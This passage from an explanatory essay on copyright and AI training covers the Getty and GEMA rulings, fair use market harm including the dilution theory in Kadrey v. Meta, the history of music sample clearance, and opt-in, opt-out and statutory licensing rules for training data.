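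Getty argued that making the model's weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability AI had done so in Britain, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026). Justice Joanna Smith focused more on what the weights contained. The law firm CMS reports that she accepted that a model could be an "article" even though it is intangible. But she held that a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy (quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

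Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because early versions of Stable Diffusion had sometimes put its watermark on new images. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* reports that Smith held Stability AI responsible for this, not the users who wrote the prompts. The watermark is the closest thing in the case to the newspaper Picasso pasted into his collages. It presumably appeared on a great many training pictures, so the model learned to reproduce it but not most of the photographs underneath.

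In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she called a novel and important point with a real prospect of success. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and no judgment had appeared by early December. If Getty wins, a model could count as an infringing copy because of how its developer made it, even if it contains no pictures, and whether it is a collage would then matter much less in Britain.

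Getty is also suing Stability in California over more than 12 million photographs. In April 2026 a judge let most of the case proceed (Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026)).

### A Munich court finds one

The second ruling came from the Munich Regional Court. GEMA, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 German composers, songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The judges held that OpenAI infringed copyright both when its models memorised the lyrics and when ChatGPT reproduced them for users, according to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*.

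OpenAI relied on the German exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. The judges decided that the exception did not cover memorisation because, they reasoned, a song that stays in the finished model no longer serves any analysis and is just a copy that the company has kept. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that they also noted that the models gave the tokens of the memorised lyrics very high probabilities, often close to 100 per cent. Cooper and colleagues collected much the same kind of evidence for books.

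OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and no decision had appeared a year later. The ruling covers only the nine songs. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges pointed to a Hungarian case before the EU's highest court that could settle some of the same questions. An adviser to that court has since suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*).

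The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Smith was considering a whole image model and an argument that did not depend on finding any particular photograph in it, while the Munich judges had nine songs and a chatbot that could reproduce their lyrics. Both asked whether the model contained the work, and research on memorisation makes "no" a reasonable answer for most of Getty's photographs and "yes" a reasonable answer for the nine sets of well-known lyrics. Smith's wording was too broad if she meant that Stable Diffusion stores no protected pictures, since researchers had recovered about a hundred from an early version. But Getty would have needed to show that the versions it sued over stored some of its own photographs.

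### What a court could order

A judge who finds that a canvas infringes can order the artist to hand it over, as Judge Batts did with Prince's unsold works. American courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and Cooper and colleagues point out that this could include a model. But a model has millions of sources, compared with one or two for most canvases. Destroying Llama 3.1 70B because it contains *1984* would also destroy everything it learned from books it did not memorise and from material that nobody owns.

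A narrower order would require the company to remove only the memorised work. That is currently difficult because the work is not stored in any one place in the model file. The Munich judges recognised this difficulty but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a company might do so with output filters, licences or retraining. A filter would leave the lyrics in the weights, which the judges had treated as an infringement in itself, so the company would still need a licence or a new model.

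A filter is even less useful once a developer has published the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it. Each download may also count as distributing a copy of every book the model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, but they think it could. They would be less willing to protect a developer that had made memorisation more likely, for example by deliberately repeating certain books in the training data.

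American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. If a model had memorised 500 registered books, a court that treated the model as a copy of them could award at most $75 million. If the model counted as a copy of all 196,640 books in Books3, the limit would be about $29 billion. Developers therefore have a strong financial reason to insist on proof that a model memorised each book, and to remove duplicates before training so that it memorises less.

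That need for separate proof is a problem for class actions. Cooper and colleagues argue that memorisation varies too much between works for one group of plaintiffs to represent everyone. Lemley, one of the lead authors, has represented AI companies in copyright cases, but the figures support the argument. The artists in *Andersen* will face this objection at the hearing in 2027. The objection is much weaker against their claim about training, because whether the companies copied a picture to train a model does not depend on whether the model later retained it.

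An order against the model would achieve little for an artist whose work the model did not memorise. Suppose Orrick ordered Stability AI to retrain without Andersen's cartoons. If Dai and Gifford's results hold at that scale, the new model would produce almost the same pictures as the old one, including those that compete with hers. Andersen would do better to seek payment for the training copies, or an order that stops the company from copying her work again.

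## What harm to the original's market counts

Whether competition from generated works, like the pictures that compete with Sarah Andersen's cartoons, can defeat a fair use defence depends on the fourth factor, the effect on the market. Lawyers argue about three kinds of harm under this factor:

- Substitution: buyers take the copy in place of the original or of a licensed version. A reader who gets a whole novel out of a chatbot has no need to buy it.
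- Lost licence fees: the copier does not pay the fee that the owner charges, or could charge, for that use.
- Market dilution: a flood of competing works that do not themselves copy the original takes some of its buyers or makes it harder to find.

Courts agree that substitution counts as harm, meaning that people buy the new work in place of the original. The appropriation art cases also considered lost licence fees, with mixed results. They did not consider dilution, where a flood of new works reduces demand for the original, because one artist can hardly produce enough work to cause it.

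### Criticism and replacement

In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court distinguished between a new work that replaces the original and one that puts people off it. The publisher might have lost sales if 2 Live Crew's taunts persuaded listeners that "Oh, Pretty Woman" was silly. The Court, like Leval, did not count such losses, but it would count sales lost because people bought the rap version instead of Orbison's and found that it served them as well.

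The Court treated lost licence fees similarly. Owners rarely license mockery of their own work, so the publisher could not count a lost fee for a parody as market harm. But 2 Live Crew had also made a rap song, and the publisher might have wanted to license a rap version that was not a parody. Neither side had offered useful evidence about that market, so the justices sent the case back to the lower courts.

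Koons's cases show that market harm can depend on the owner's business. In *Rogers*, the judges thought another artist might want to buy the right to make a sculpture of "Puppies", and that Koons's sculpture had shrunk that market. They also worried that he could sell photographs of the sculpture that competed with Rogers's notecards. They required little proof because courts then presumed that commercial copying caused harm. *Campbell* later limited that presumption to plain duplication. Blanch, by contrast, admitted that she had never licensed a photograph for use in visual art, so the judges in her case found no market that Koons had damaged.

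In *Cariou*, the judges relied on the fact that Cariou and Prince sold to different buyers. A developer could similarly argue that most people who use its chatbot to write software would not have bought a novel instead. That is probably true, but the argument does not cover users who want something to read.

### Fees that depend on the ruling

If a use is fair, the copier owes no licence fee, so the owner has not lost one. A judge who counts the missing fee as harm, and then relies on that harm to find the use unfair, has assumed what the judge was meant to decide. This circularity objection applies to every fair use case, because the owner can always say that the copier should have paid.

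The Second Circuit responded to the objection that counting lost licensing fees is circular in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about an oil company photocopying journal articles. The court counted only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The publishers' lost fees counted because companies could already buy permission to photocopy through the Copyright Clearance Center. The court thought copying was less fair when the copier had a practical way to pay. Judge Dennis Jacobs, dissenting, thought the reasoning was still circular.

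Jacobs had a point, because companies have little reason to buy photocopying licences unless they fear that copying without one is illegal. But *Texaco* narrows the problem, because an owner can't invent a market for a lawsuit and a court can look at whether anyone is buying licences.

The same court added another limit in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). A publisher had printed small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in an illustrated history of the band, after failing to agree on a fee with the copyright owner. The judges found this use transformative and held that an owner cannot claim lost fees for a transformative use, even if other users pay such fees. Texaco could not make this argument because its researchers kept the articles to read, as subscribers did.

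Lost fees add little to the analysis, because they don't count if training is transformative, and if it isn't, the first factor already weighs heavily against the developer.

The AI rulings fit this pattern. Bibas thought Ross's use was not transformative and held that the effect on "a potential market for AI training data is enough", a holding that *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* discusses. Alsup and Chhabria both found training highly transformative and refused to count lost licensing fees as market harm. Chhabria said it did not matter whether a market for training licences existed, because authors are not entitled to monopolise it.

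Copyright owners still argue that lost licence fees count as market harm. Lawrence Spiwak, president of the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, told Jahner that developers already pay for training data, so a court should be able to find harm to that market without examining any outputs. The Copyright Alliance (2026) tells Judge Stein that "robust" markets for training licences exist. Sag replies that a deal to gain access to data, or to avoid a lawsuit, does not establish a broader market for permission to train. Stein has to follow both *Texaco* and the Grateful Dead decision, so he will probably have to decide whether training is transformative before deciding whether the fees count.

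### Why Judge Chhabria thought dilution would often win

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and using them to train its Llama models. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025, but he wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, because the models' output could dilute the market for those works.

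He started from the purpose of copyright, which is to preserve people's incentive to create. For that reason, he considered market harm the most important factor, so a use could be highly transformative and still be unfair. He argued that someone who buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person has substituted one for the other, even if the two books share no sentences. He called this "indirect substitution", a term he took from an article by Sag, who had argued that such harm should not count.

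Courts had previously paid little attention to indirect substitution because a single new work rarely takes many sales from an older one. Chhabria thought language models were different because they can produce millions of works with very little human time or creativity. Google's book search, by contrast, could at most show people parts of existing books.

He expected the damage to vary with the author and the kind of work. Generated books would take few sales from Agatha Christie, because her readers want books she wrote, but they might stop the next Christie from getting noticed. He thought news articles and gardening guides were more exposed than novels, because readers want accurate information from them and care less about who wrote it. Memoirs seemed safer to him because people read them for the author.

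Chhabria also distinguished *Sega*, in which Accolade's games lawfully competed with Sega's. He reasoned that Accolade had not benefited from Sega's creative expression, whereas a model writes better because it has trained on well-written books.

This is the most doubtful part of Chhabria's argument. Llama may well have learned from the authors' expression, but much of what it learned was style, and he wrote in the same opinion that style is not copyrightable. His better point is that Meta copied whole books to train Llama and asked the court to excuse that copying. The fourth factor concerns the effect of the copying, and the statute's text does not require that effect to come through an infringing output.

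In *Bartz*, Alsup had said that such competition is not the kind of displacement that "concerns the Copyright Act". Chhabria rejected his comparison with schoolchildren because of the difference in scale. Scale explains why the harm might be large, but not by itself why competition that is harmless to copyright in small amounts becomes relevant in large ones. Chhabria needs his argument about incentives to explain that.

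### Why Meta won anyway

The plaintiffs had relied on the other two kinds of harm. Chhabria refused to count the lost licence fees, and the evidence of substitution was weak because neither side's expert had got more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of Llama. Cooper and colleagues later found that one Llama model had memorised most of a book by Coates, which suggests that at least one plaintiff might have done better with a different extraction test.

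The authors' complaint did not mention dilution, and neither did their own motion for judgment. Meta, meanwhile, had an expert who found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of their books in the period shortly afterwards. The authors answered with a few pages from an expert report that cited articles about AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Chhabria said this left four questions open:

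1. Can Llama produce such books, or only other models?
2. What are the generated books, and do they compete with these authors' books?
3. How many sales do they take?
4. How much worse is the threat because developers could train on copyrighted books?

The hardest question is what to measure the harm against. Chhabria would count only the additional harm from training on protected books. He did not want to compare the current market with one without language models, because a model trained only on works out of copyright might also produce a great many novels.

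The authors asked the judge to infer the harm, as the Second Circuit had done in a case about a website that gave readers complete copies of books. He refused because the inference here required a much longer chain of guesses. Although Meta had the burden of proving fair use, it had offered some evidence about the market, while the authors had offered only speculation. He admitted that the result might be in "significant tension with reality". The ruling binds only the thirteen authors who sued.

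Chhabria wrote that if dilution defeats fair use, developers will not have to stop training, but they will have to pay copyright owners or use other books. An author who can prove dilution may therefore still receive a licence fee, even though the loss of that fee does not itself count as harm.

### The Copyright Office and its critics

The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed the dilution theory a few weeks earlier, in its report on AI training. It considered lost sales, dilution and lost licensing separately and concluded that all three could count. The Office acknowledged that dilution was "uncharted territory", but noted that the statute refers to the effect on the market without limiting the kind of effect. It reasoned that if thousands of generated romance novels go on sale, the human authors whose novels trained the model will probably sell fewer. Generated songs can also take a share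 of the royalties that a streaming service divides among musicians.

The Office took an approach to licences similar to the one in *Texaco*. It said the lack of a licence should count against a developer where a workable market exists, but not where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable.

The Office's position was awkward from the start. The Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, the day before the Office released its report on 9 May 2025, and reportedly fired the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the release, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). The report was a "pre-publication" version, and the Office had not issued a final one by that July, as HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025) notes. Developers can also quote the report's statement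 that training a model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative".

According to Sag's account of its September 2026 filing, the Justice Department now opposes the Office's theory, calling its reasoning "threadbare" and arguing that copyright protects expression and does not shield authors from competition. Nobody can own the romance genre, so on this view a new romance novel that takes readers from an old one causes no copyright injury. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, similarly calls the theory new and untested. In April, EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argued against dilution before Judge Lee in the song lyrics dispute, and OpenAI (2026) is arguing against it before Stein.

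The Justice Department also dismisses Chhabria's discussion as a remark that did not affect the outcome and that he made without full argument from the parties. It is right that the discussion did not affect the outcome, and no other judge has to follow it. But the complaint about missing argument is a little unfair, because his opinion cites both the hearing and a brief in which law professors argued that dilution should not count.

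Sag's brief raises a different objection, that individual rights are a poor fit for "speculative collective harms". Each author can sue only over her own book, but the flood of competing novels comes from training on all the books together and would have been just as large without hers. Dai and Gifford's experiments suggest the same is true of pictures, since removing one artist's work from a large collection barely changed the results.

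The likely reply relies on *Campbell*, in which the Supreme Court told courts to consider what would happen if conduct "of the sort engaged in by the defendant" became widespread. A court can therefore look beyond the single copy at issue. But this helps the author only if the relevant conduct is training on everyone's books. If it is many companies each training on her book, the amount of competing AI output would still be about the same without her book. *Campbell* concerned one song, so the Court had no reason to choose between these two readings.

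Sag accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances. An author might therefore be able to show harm if generated works take the place of her expression, even if they aren't similar enough to infringe.

### Evidence from Amazon

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had little evidence about generated books beyond news reports. Ginsburg and Dhillon (2026) have since provided much better evidence in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They examined 14,419 self-published genre-fiction books sold on Amazon from 2023 to 2026, ran AI-detection software on the full texts, and matched the books to daily sales records. None of the books included a disclosure of whether it contained AI text.

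Books in which the software found more than 25 per cent AI text made up a large share of the catalogue and a smaller share of sales, though their share of sales grew over time. They also took more of the top sales ranks once held by books without detected AI text, whose losses were largest in genres where AI text was common.

Over the period, the number of books with sales in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Average revenue per selling book therefore fell by more than half. But the average includes many new books that may have sold only a few copies, and total revenue rose, so a typical author's income did not necessarily halve.

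Books without AI text lost the most where many titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. That would fit the Copyright Office's concern about shared royalties, because the service pays authors from a common fund based on how many of their pages subscribers read. Subscribers can also try an unknown book at no extra cost, which may bring generated books more readers.

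The study partly answers Chhabria's second and third questions, because it identifies the competing books and tracks their sales. It does not show which model generated them, so it could not by itself prove that Llama or ChatGPT was responsible. It also does not show how well the books would have sold if developers had trained only on licensed or older works. Detection software makes mistakes, and genres may have differed in other ways that affected sales.

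One of the study's results may matter even to judges who reject dilution. Among the top sellers, books with substantial AI text shared more distinctive language with existing books than other books did, and those that shared more also earned more. The overlap does not prove infringement, since a distinctive phrase may be too short to protect. But it suggests that some of the competition may come from earlier authors' expression, which is closer to what Sag has in mind.

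Evidence about commissioned art is weaker. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites reports from costume designers, game animators and children's book illustrators who have lost work to AI. These reports show that the problem is real for some people, but not how common it is or how much of it comes from training on protected pictures. The same paper reports that the first fully AI-generated feature film to reach cinemas, made in China, failed at the box office in October 2026 despite high expectations. As Chhabria predicted, audiences accept generated work more readily in some markets than in others.

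### An invented example: one illustrator's losses

Suppose an illustrator of children's books charges $400 for a commission, and this year she loses 34 commissions to an image generator trained on her pictures without permission. In four cases, the client used a generated picture that nearly copied one of hers. In the other 30, the generated pictures looked nothing like her work. The developer might also have paid her $50 for a training licence.

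| Harms that count | Losses counted | Lost income |
|---|---|---:|
| Substitution only | 4 commissions | $1,600 |
| Substitution and licence fees | 4 commissions and the licence | $1,650 |
| Substitution and dilution | 34 commissions | $13,600 |
| All three | 34 commissions and the licence | $13,650 |

Alsup's reasoning leads to the first row and Chhabria's to the third. The second row follows from *Texaco* if training is not transformative and a market for such licences exists or is likely to develop. The Copyright Office would accept the last row if she could show a workable licensing market. These sums help decide whether the copying was fair, but they are not the damages she would receive if she won.

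The Justice Department would count even less harm against the training than the first row shows, because it treats outputs as a separate use. The illustrator could still sue over the four near-copies. If another client dropped her because a generated parody made her drawings look ridiculous, that loss would not count under any of these theories, as *Campbell* makes clear.

The third row also assumes that she would have kept all 30 commissions if the developer had not trained on protected work. If a generator trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright pictures would have taken 20 of them anyway, Chhabria's comparison counts only the other ten. With the four near-copies, the total falls to 14 commissions, or $5,600. If the court instead asks what would have happened had the developer left out only her pictures, she would probably have lost all 30 to the generator anyway, and her claim would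 cover only the four near-copies.

Her neighbour, who illustrates similar books but has never put a picture online, might lose 30 commissions to the generator too. He has no copyright claim, because the developer never copied his work. Yet if the purpose of counting dilution is to preserve the incentive to draw, his loss matters as much as hers.

The illustrator would also have to prove her losses. Amazon's sales ranks are public, but a client who stops commissioning her may never say why, and the pictures that replaced hers may not show which generator made them.

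## Permission, refusal and payment

An illustrator who learns that a developer trained a model on her pictures might object that nobody asked her, that nobody paid her, or that nobody named her. People tend to call each of these a lack of consent, but they involve different rights:

- The right to refuse: the owner can say no, for any reason and whatever the price.
- The right to be paid: the user owes the owner money but does not need her agreement.
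- The right to be credited: the user must name the author, whether or not anyone pays.

A single licence can deal with permission, refusal and payment. When *Vanity Fair* licensed Lynn Goldsmith's portrait of Prince in 1984, she could have refused, and she got $400 and the promise of a credit.

A copyright owner can't stop a fair use and has no right to be paid for it. Credit is different, because American law gives most authors no general right to it. A 1990 statute gives painters and sculptors a right to have their names on their work, but it covers only originals and small signed editions. Some publishers have instead relied on a law against removing authors' names and copyright notices, which developers sometimes strip out when they clean text. EFF, a digital rights group, lists several early AI cases in which courts dismissed such claims. In one, the judge found that the news publisher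 Raw Story had not plausibly alleged any actual harm.

### When the owner says no

2 Live Crew offered Roy Orbison's publisher payment and credit for their version of "Oh, Pretty Woman," then released it without permission after the publisher refused. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court held that the refusal did not count against them. The opposite rule would punish people for asking and let owners suppress mockery by declining to license it.

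An author who turns down an AI developer is not suppressing criticism of her book, so the point about mockery carries little weight for training. The rest of the reasoning still applies. A developer that asks for licences, finds them too expensive and trains anyway is in no worse legal position for having asked, though its negotiations may be evidence that a licensing market exists.

Fair use law may favour owners who want to be paid for their work over owners who don't want it used at all. A photograph agency that sells training licences can point to lost fees, subject to the circularity problem, but a novelist who would refuse every offer will find it harder to show that she lost any.

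### What it costs to clear a sample

Music sampling is the one field in which court rulings made licensing standard practice. After *Grand Upright* in 1991, record labels refused to release albums with uncleared samples, and *Bridgeport* reinforced this practice in 2005. A producer usually needs two licences for each sample, one for the recording and one for the composition. Owners can charge whatever they like, as WNYC's *The Case For Legalizing Sampling* points out.

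Licensing samples cost little at first. According to FindLaw, the producers of the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989) licensed 105 songs for around $250,000, or about $2,400 each. McLeod and DiCola, who interviewed more than 100 musicians, managers, lawyers and others for *Creative License*, estimated that at later rates the album would have lost about $20 million on sales of 2.5 million copies. *A Call For Change in Copyright Law* (Willey, 2014) gives their estimated losses per copy as $7.87 for *Paul's Boutique* and $4.47 for Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet* (1990). McLeod called the estimates "extremely conservative" in the Los Angeles Times' *Beastie Boys’ sampling in ‘Paul’s Boutique’ again in spotlight* (2012).

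No label would have released an album on those terms, so the figures show how unaffordable this kind of music had become rather than how much money anyone lost.

The cost rises so fast because each owner wants a share of the same song. In McLeod and DiCola's list of plausible prices, a moderate use of a well-known artist's song costs $15,000 for the recording and 40 per cent of the new composition. Two such samples leave the new song's writers with 20 per cent. A third would bring the total to 120 per cent, so the producer would have to drop a sample or persuade an owner to take a smaller share.

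Getting permission is harder when the sampled song itself contains samples. "Fight the Power" has 20, and a producer who wanted to sample it would also need permission from the publishers of the songs it samples, as McLeod explains in Techdirt's *How Copyright Law Makes Sample-Based Music Impossibly Expensive*. If one owner refuses, the producer may have wasted the time and money spent on the others.

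De La Soul's 1989 debut was missing from streaming services for years while the group and its former label argued over who should pay for uncleared samples. Fordham IPLJ's *If we want good music we need to let people sample freely* (2023) reports that even after a new company resolved the dispute, the group had to re-record several songs because the owners "couldn't or wouldn't clear them".

### Who stopped sampling, and who gained

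In *Hip-hop sampling aesthetics and the legacy of Grand Upright v. Warner* (2023), the musicologist McLeish counted the samples in 307 hip-hop songs from the *Billboard* charts of 1988 to 1993. The average rose to 4.45 samples per song in 1990 and fell to 2.54 in 1993. One Public Enemy song from 1988 has 23 identifiable samples, but no song from 1993 in the study has more than seven.

Producers kept sampling, and only 6 per cent of the 1993 songs had no samples, compared with 15 per cent in 1988. They mostly cut the brief shouts and horn blasts that punctuate a song, and kept the long loops that hold it together. They also replayed old songs in the studio more often, so that they did not need to license the original recording. About 60 per cent of the 1993 songs contained a replayed passage, up from 38 per cent a year earlier.

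Tastes changed in the same years, as the gangsta rap of Dr. Dre and Snoop Doggy Dogg took over the charts, and McLeish warns against treating the correlation as proof of cause. Watson (2024), in *Copyright and the Production of Hip Hop Music*, estimated the effect of the 1991 ruling and found a similar pattern. Artists used fewer samples, from a narrower range of music, but were about as likely as before to use at least one. The number of samples fell most among the most prominent artists, who presumably had the most to lose from a lawsuit. But Brandao Saude, in a master's thesis that also used chart hits, found no clear causal effect on the number of samples. The ruling probably helped to end dense collage, but it is hard to say how much of the decline it caused.

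The effect of *Bridgeport* alone is even harder to measure, because labels had already been clearing samples for more than a decade. *Copyright Protection and Cumulative Creation* tracks how often later musicians reused early twentieth-century songs, so its results don't depend on any one ruling. It estimates that copyrighted songs were reused less than half as often as they would have been in the public domain. That estimate combines the effects of high prices, refusals and owners nobody could find, which have different implications for which rule to choose.

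Labels and publishers probably gained the most from clearance, since they owned most of the rights and had large back catalogues to license. Some older musicians gained too. Suzanne Vega earned new income from dozens of songs that used "Tom's Diner", and labels reissued George Clinton's out-of-print albums after younger artists had sampled them. But Clyde Stubblefield, who played the drum break on "Funky Drummer", had no share in the copyright of either the song or the recording, so he had no right to refuse a sample or to be paid for one.

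Willey reports that independent producers wait longer and pay more for clearances because they don't know the right people at the publishing companies. Some release their music without clearing it and hope that nobody sues. Replaying a part instead of sampling it is cheaper but does not always sound the same. Hank Shocklee, one of Public Enemy's producers, complained that a newly recorded instrument "hits more like a pillow than a piece of wood".

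### Whether samples helped the songs they came from

If sampling a song increases its sales, the owner has less reason to object. Schuster, Mitchell and Brown (2019) found in *Sampling Increases Music Sales* that songs sampled in the hits of 2006 to 2015 sold more afterwards. The increase was larger when the new song used the original's lyrics or repeated the sample throughout.

Studies of hits can miss how a bad new song affects the song it samples. Bedi and Schuster (2023), in *Measuring Fair Use's Market Effect*, ran experiments that varied what people learned about sampled songs. When people disliked the new song, they also thought less of the one it sampled. An owner may therefore have a commercial reason to want to hear the new song before licensing a sample.

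Schuster and colleagues want courts to adopt a limited presumption that sampling is fair use. Higher sales of the sampled songs are not enough to justify this. A successful film often sells copies of the novel it is based on, and the studio still needs a licence. They are more convincing when they advise record companies that licensing samples cheaply or for free can be good advertising, and owners can follow that advice without any change in the law.

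AI developers can't easily argue that their use of recordings advertises the originals. A listener who recognises a sample or reads about it can look for the original record, but a user who generates a song usually can't tell which recordings the model was trained on. A credit that had to list ten million recordings would not help much.

### Four possible rules

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a photographer's pictures. The law could adopt any of four rules, which differ in what happens if she never replies and if she objects:

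| Rule | She never replies | She objects | What she earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | No training | No training | Whatever she negotiates |
| Opt-out | Training goes ahead | No training | Nothing, unless she opts out and then sells a licence |
| Payment without refusal | Training goes ahead | Training goes ahead | A standard fee |
| Free use | Training goes ahead | Training goes ahead | Nothing |

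The best argument for an opt-in rule is that nobody can bargain unless they can refuse. Opt-in also suits training better than the history of music sampling suggests. When a song depends on one guitar riff, the riff's owner can block it, but a developer can leave out almost any single picture with no noticeable effect on the model, so no single owner can hold up the project.

The main objection to requiring permission is the cost of finding every owner. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on two billion captioned pictures. If tracing the owner of each one cost $5, the search would cost $10 billion before anyone received a fee. Picture agencies and collecting societies, which license many owners' works together, could greatly reduce this cost. But developers would still have to leave out works whose owners nobody can find, and they would train models mostly on large catalogues.

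The photographer can't hold up the project, and for the same reason she would have little bargaining power. EFF puts the market for training data at $2.5 billion. If all of it went to the owners of those two billion pictures, they would get $1.25 per picture. She could keep her work out of the model, but she would probably need to negotiate as part of a group to get a good price.

Refusal can also be expensive to enforce. Complete Music Update's *Kanye loses uncleared sample lawsuit* (2026) reports that Kanye West lost a case over a sample in an early version of "Hurricane", but that the company that sued him still lost money after legal costs. A photographer would find it harder to prove what is in a private training set than a musician would to hear a sample in a song.

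An **opt-out** rule lets developers use works whose owners never come forward, and only people who object have to act. This makes it much cheaper than opt-in while still letting a determined owner refuse.

But silence is poor evidence of agreement when most people have never heard of the developer. An owner may also have no control over the copy that gets used. Donald Graham's portrait of a Rastafarian reached Richard Prince through another person's Instagram account, so a notice on Graham's website would not have helped. Objecting after training may be too late, because it is difficult to remove a work from a finished model. Large publishers can monitor how their works are used and negotiate licences by refusing permission, while an individual is more likely to miss the chance to refuse.

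Copyright law can entitle owners to payment without letting them refuse permission. American law already does this for cover songs. Once a song has been released, anyone may record a new version without the songwriter's agreement by paying a rate fixed by law. Carter's *Statutorily Stifling* proposes a similar system for samples. Courts can also reach this result in individual cases by awarding damages for infringement without ordering the infringer to stop. The Supreme Court suggested in a footnote in *Campbell* that this might sometimes be the better remedy when a parody goes beyond fair use.

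A standard fee for training would remove the need to negotiate with millions of people, and a fund could hold the money for owners who couldn't be found. Dividing the money would be harder. A cover version uses one identifiable song, but Dai and Gifford's experiments suggest that a large image model's output often can't be traced to any particular picture or artist. Paying the same amount for every file would give the most money to whoever owned the most files. No fee would satisfy people who object to training on principle.

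**Free use.** If developers need no licences, they don't have to find copyright owners or pay them fees, which matters most to small companies and university researchers. EFF worries that if licences are required, only wealthy companies will be able to shape AI. It also argues that stronger copyright would not protect creative jobs from automation. That is partly right, because an illustrator could still lose commissions to a model trained on licensed work.

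The objection is that the people whose work makes the models possible get neither money nor a say. Lin argues that fair use currently benefits technology companies and film studios and harms individual artists. But licensing could also favour large companies, because studios and publishers own so many of the works developers want. An illustrator who has sold her copyright to a publisher can't refuse to license the work, and her contract may not entitle her to any of the fee.

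Under every rule that produces payments, creators depend on their contracts for their share of the money. A law could stop publishers from keeping the whole fee by reserving a share for creators. Without such a law, stronger copyright may mostly transfer money from technology companies to media companies.

### Licensing deals so far

EFF notes that OpenAI and Google have made multimillion-dollar deals with copyright owners such as Reddit and the *Wall Street Journal*. Reddit's users wrote its posts, so such deals can be made with little involvement from the writers. EFF thinks developers sign these deals to avoid lawsuits, even though it considers training almost certainly fair use. If developers do sign for that reason, the prices partly reflect what a lawsuit might cost, and they could fall if developers win in court.

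The record industry has tested licensing for generated music. The three largest record companies sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. The settlements included licences for new services, and the labels said artists could choose whether to take part. Udio also stopped its users from downloading the songs they generated, so Universal's agreement affected outputs as well as training.

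These deals are good evidence that a developer can license a large body of popular music when a few companies control it. They are weaker evidence about illustration or photography, where millions of people own their own work. The companies did not publish the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell how much an ordinary performer will earn.

Books provide a clearer example of opt-in. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins asked some of its non-fiction authors whether an AI company could train on their books for three years, and offered $2,500 per title to those who agreed. But HarperCollins already knew who its authors were and how to reach them, and nobody has a similar list of the people who made the pictures on the open web.

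Whether licensing can work at scale is also at issue in the OpenAI case before Judge Stein. Hendrix reports that the Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency CAA filed a brief arguing that training licences are workable. The actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh joined it. They say in the brief that they do not advocate any outcome, but their argument supports the authors' and publishers' claim to lost licence fees.

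### What creators say they want

Creators who answer surveys mostly want both permission and payment. In a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, 90 per cent of the writers who responded said authors should be paid for the use of their work in training, and 65 per cent supported collective licensing. When the British government consulted the public, 88 per cent of those who responded through its online form wanted to require licences in all cases. Only 3 per cent chose the government's preferred option, a copyright exception with an opt-out for rights holders.

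Neither result comes from a random sample. The Authors Guild campaigns on this issue and is suing OpenAI, and people who answer a government consultation tend to have strong views. Even so, the gap between 88 and 3 per cent is too large to dismiss as evidence of what organised and motivated creators think.

The surveys provide less evidence of what creators would give up. A writer who wants both a veto and a fee might give up the veto for a guaranteed payment, or might prefer to keep it and earn nothing. Support for collective licensing does not show which they would choose, because some schemes let members withdraw particular works and others don't.

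Creators also disagree. According to Hendrix, the film-maker Ken Burns joined a brief for the plaintiffs in the OpenAI case, while the writer Kevin Kelly and the musician Trevor Lawrence Jr. joined briefs for the defendants. Either an opt-in or an opt-out rule could accommodate this disagreement, since Burns could withhold his films and Kelly could offer his books for free. The choice between the two rules matters most for the many people who will never answer a survey, join a brief or reply to a developer's email.

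## Rules for acquiring, documenting and licensing training data

A developer can respect an owner's refusal, or pay the owner, only if it knows which works it copied and where it got them. Developers already have some duties to keep track of this, but they come from different places and few apply everywhere.

| Copy | Duty | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Don't take works from pirate libraries | The *Bartz* ruling, by one American trial judge; the EU's 2019 copyright directive |
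| Acquisition | Leave out works whose owners have opted out | The EU directive |
| Training | Publish a summary of the training data | The EU's AI Act; a California law |
| Training | Record why each source was needed | No statute, but American judges ask |
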